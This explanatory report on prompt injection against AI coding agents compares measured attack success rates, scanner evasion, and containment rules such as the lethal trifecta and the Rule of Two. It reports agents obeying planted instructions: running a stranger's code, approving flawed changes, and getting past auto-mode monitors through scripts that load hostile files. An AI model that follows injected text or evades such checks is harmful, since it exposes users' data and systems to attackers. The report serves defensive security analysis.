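A workflow can delete HTML comments and invisible characters from outsiders' text before a model receives it. This filter needs few resources and stopped all 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay.

But attackers don't need to hide their instructions. The attacker who targeted Cline put them in an issue title, and Tenet's fake error reports and Axiom's setup notes were also in plain view.

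### How well current models resist injection

Training a model to resist injected instructions protects users without any setup, but the measured strength of that protection depends heavily on the attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes results on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, built the set with UK and US government institutes from attacks submitted to public competitions. With up to 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, and 0.3% in coding scenarios. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

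Gray Swan also has a program, Shade, that improves its attack texts by trial and error. The company trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. "Probes" are automatic checks for planted instructions in tool results. All four models used extended thinking.

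| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

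On the same 40 scenarios, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with one version of Shade to 90.93% with the other. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a better one.

Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know how a target has set up its agent, and each attempt risks detection. This argument is fair for a company's private systems but weaker for open-source projects, since anyone can copy their public workflow files and practise on them, as Khan did with Cline's. Detection is also unreliable: most of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were still online months later.

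The Fable figures partly measure Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in Fable's place when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests is triggered. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the filter may have diverted the texts that looked most like attacks, so this result could overstate Fable's own resistance. The combined rate is the one that matters to users. A filter meant to prevent misuse was passing hostile text to a less resistant model, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

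These details make figures from different months hard to compare. Anthropic's June system card lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive coding attacks on Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026). The September card lists 9.70% and 86.87% for the same model. Fable 5 may not have become weaker, because the September tests included answers from Opus 4.8 and the 86.87% figure comes from a better attacker.

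*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Sol on indirect injection was 97.13% in October, a failure rate of 2.87%, or about one in 35. This score isn't comparable to Anthropic's because the two companies used different tests.

*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes an independent test that one person ran in July. The tester asked Fable 5 to summarise a repository that contained only a simple README. In ten runs, the agent ran untrusted code four times and refused after a closer look twice. Safety classifiers intervened in the other four runs. Opus 4.8 ran the code more reliably. Ten runs are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that merely asking an agent to summarise a project can lead it to run a stranger's code.

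### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 63% of the time:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63**

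Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. With probes on, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If every attempt had had that chance, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Shade succeeded in 18 scenarios and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 22.

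The same pattern appears in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th attempt, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

Attackers improve their odds when they learn from their failures. The system built by Yang and colleagues did this by revising how it disguised its attack after each refusal.

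Attempts against different victims are also linked if the victims use the same model. If 100 projects receive the same text, and it has a 1% chance of working on their shared model, then in the extreme case either all 100 agents obey it or none do. The attacker has a 1% chance of compromising every project at once, whereas 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of compromising at least one. The average number of victims is one in both cases.

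### AI scanners

A second model can look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, or for dangerous commands in what it is about to do. Claude Code's auto mode does both. This uses extra computing and sometimes interrupts the work. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

No attack succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but this is weak evidence for the scanner. Anthropic reports that the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against its latest models with no safeguards, so the scanner had almost nothing to catch. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that a reviewing model helps, because GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19.03% of the attacks with full access and 5.83% with automatic review on.

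In a harder test of the scanners, using Shade, probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but at least one attack still worked in each of the 40 scenarios. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The auto mode classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

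Willison (2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got past auto mode on Opus 5. Claude wrote and ran an ordinary-looking script that loaded a hostile file from an archive the attacker had supplied. In a few runs, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down the harmful code. Rehberger reported success rates of up to 80%, but Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, points out that the samples were small, with three successes in five runs for the main version of the attack.

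The scanner could check the command but did not detect what the command would load. Axiom's initialisation step could cause the same problem. In another example, from Willison, a malicious package instructs the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A sandbox could prevent the theft if it blocked the helper from reading the data or connecting to the attacker.

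Separate detection products have done badly against attackers who tune their text to evade detection. Maloyan and Namiot summarise tests of six detectors with reported bypass rates below 12%. Adaptive attacks raised those rates to between 78% and 93%.

### The lethal trifecta

Since detection fails some of the time, some researchers prefer rules that limit what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that are dangerous together:

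- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

An ordinary coding agent has access to private code and tokens, reads issues and packages from strangers, and can use the network. This combination lets it read an attacker's instruction, collect a secret and send it out. Removing any one of the three stops this attack.

Willison considers the third ability the easiest to remove. He praises Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, because fixed rules enforce the limits rather than a model that an attacker could manipulate. OpenAI says the setting doesn't prevent injections from reaching the model. The company's security chief recommends it only for people at higher risk, since it makes the product less useful.

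That loss of usefulness is the most common objection to the rule. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the rule restricts. A coding agent without network access can't install a package or open a pull request. Developers can split the work, for example by letting one session research a bug on the web without access to private code and another fix it without network access.

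It is also hard to tell when an agent has lost the third ability, sending information out. Information can leave through a public comment, and in the Claude Code flaw it left through download counts on Hugging Face.

More importantly, the trifecta describes only data theft. An agent with no secrets and no network access can still delete files or approve a flawed change. In *GitInject*'s code review test, Claude approved a flawed change after reading planted guidance.

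### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers more of these harms. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes input that an attacker could control
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. This rule would have prohibited Google's triage workflow, which read strangers' issues, held cloud credentials and could edit issues, all without supervision.

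The exception for supervised agents is the rule's weakest part, because people rarely refuse a dangerous command. Supervision is more likely to work when a maintainer reviews one finished change than when a developer clicks through a hundred approval prompts.

Two properties can also be enough for an attack. Cline's triage job read strangers' text and could make changes, but it had little access to sensitive data or systems, so it might have satisfied the rule despite the shared build cache.

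The rule also leaves a gap because it covers only one session at a time. In the Black Hat attack on Codex, a run without a token left instructions for a later run that had one, so each run could look acceptable on its own. To apply the rule properly, a team has to treat any file written by an exposed agent as untrusted.

CaMeL is a more elaborate design for enforcing such boundaries in software. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and ordinary code tracks which data came from outsiders and limits where it can go. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security. CaMeL is hard to apply to coding because an agent often can't plan a fix until it has read files and error messages that an attacker might have written.

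### Can better models solve the problem?

Some of Anthropic's staff think their defences already stop most attacks. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the auto mode announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". But the announcement itself says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

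David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the opposite view, that designers should assume an attacker can fool the model and should limit the consequences. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an essay quoted in another post by Willison (2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that each proposed fix gives attackers a new method of attack. Attackers can copy the markers that separate data from instructions, claim a higher priority for their text, or attack both models when a system uses two.

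The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. If someone posts the same crude instruction on thousands of pages, a model that obeys it a tenth as often will cause roughly a tenth of the harm. But a patient attacker with one target keeps looking for text that works. Willison's statement that "99% is a failing grade" in application security refers to this second kind of attacker.

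The results against Shade support containment, because a better-trained attacker defeated Opus 5 in every scenario even with probes on. The choice of model also matters, since Sonnet 5 without probes did about as well as Opus 5 with them. Better training helps, but it doesn't yet justify giving an agent secrets that its task doesn't require.

More capable agents are also harder to contain. They are better at finding ways around obstacles, and they will use that skill for an attacker if they treat the attacker's instructions as legitimate. Willison says this is why he wants agents to have no access to harmful tools or data, although he would love Anthropic to be right.

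### What official guidance recommends

Security organisations outside government largely agree with the National Cyber Security Centre that developers should plan for some prompt injections to succeed. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. Huang and colleagues report that OWASP doesn't consider further training a complete fix. OWASP recommends giving tools only the privileges they need, filtering inputs and outputs, requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions and testing regularly with simulated attacks. Microsoft's security response team advises developers to isolate untrusted text and use fixed rules to block outgoing connections.

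In March 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, published *Prompt Injections: The Inherent Threat to Generative AI*. According to Schneider (2026), in *From LLM to agentic AI*, the report compares prompt injection to attacks that misuse a system's legitimate features instead of exploiting a flaw in its code. The report recommends including AI systems in penetration tests, in which a company pays people to attack its systems. A penetration test of a coding agent should let the attackers study the agent's real configuration and revise their injected text after each failure, because trying a list of known attacks once would miss what Shade found.
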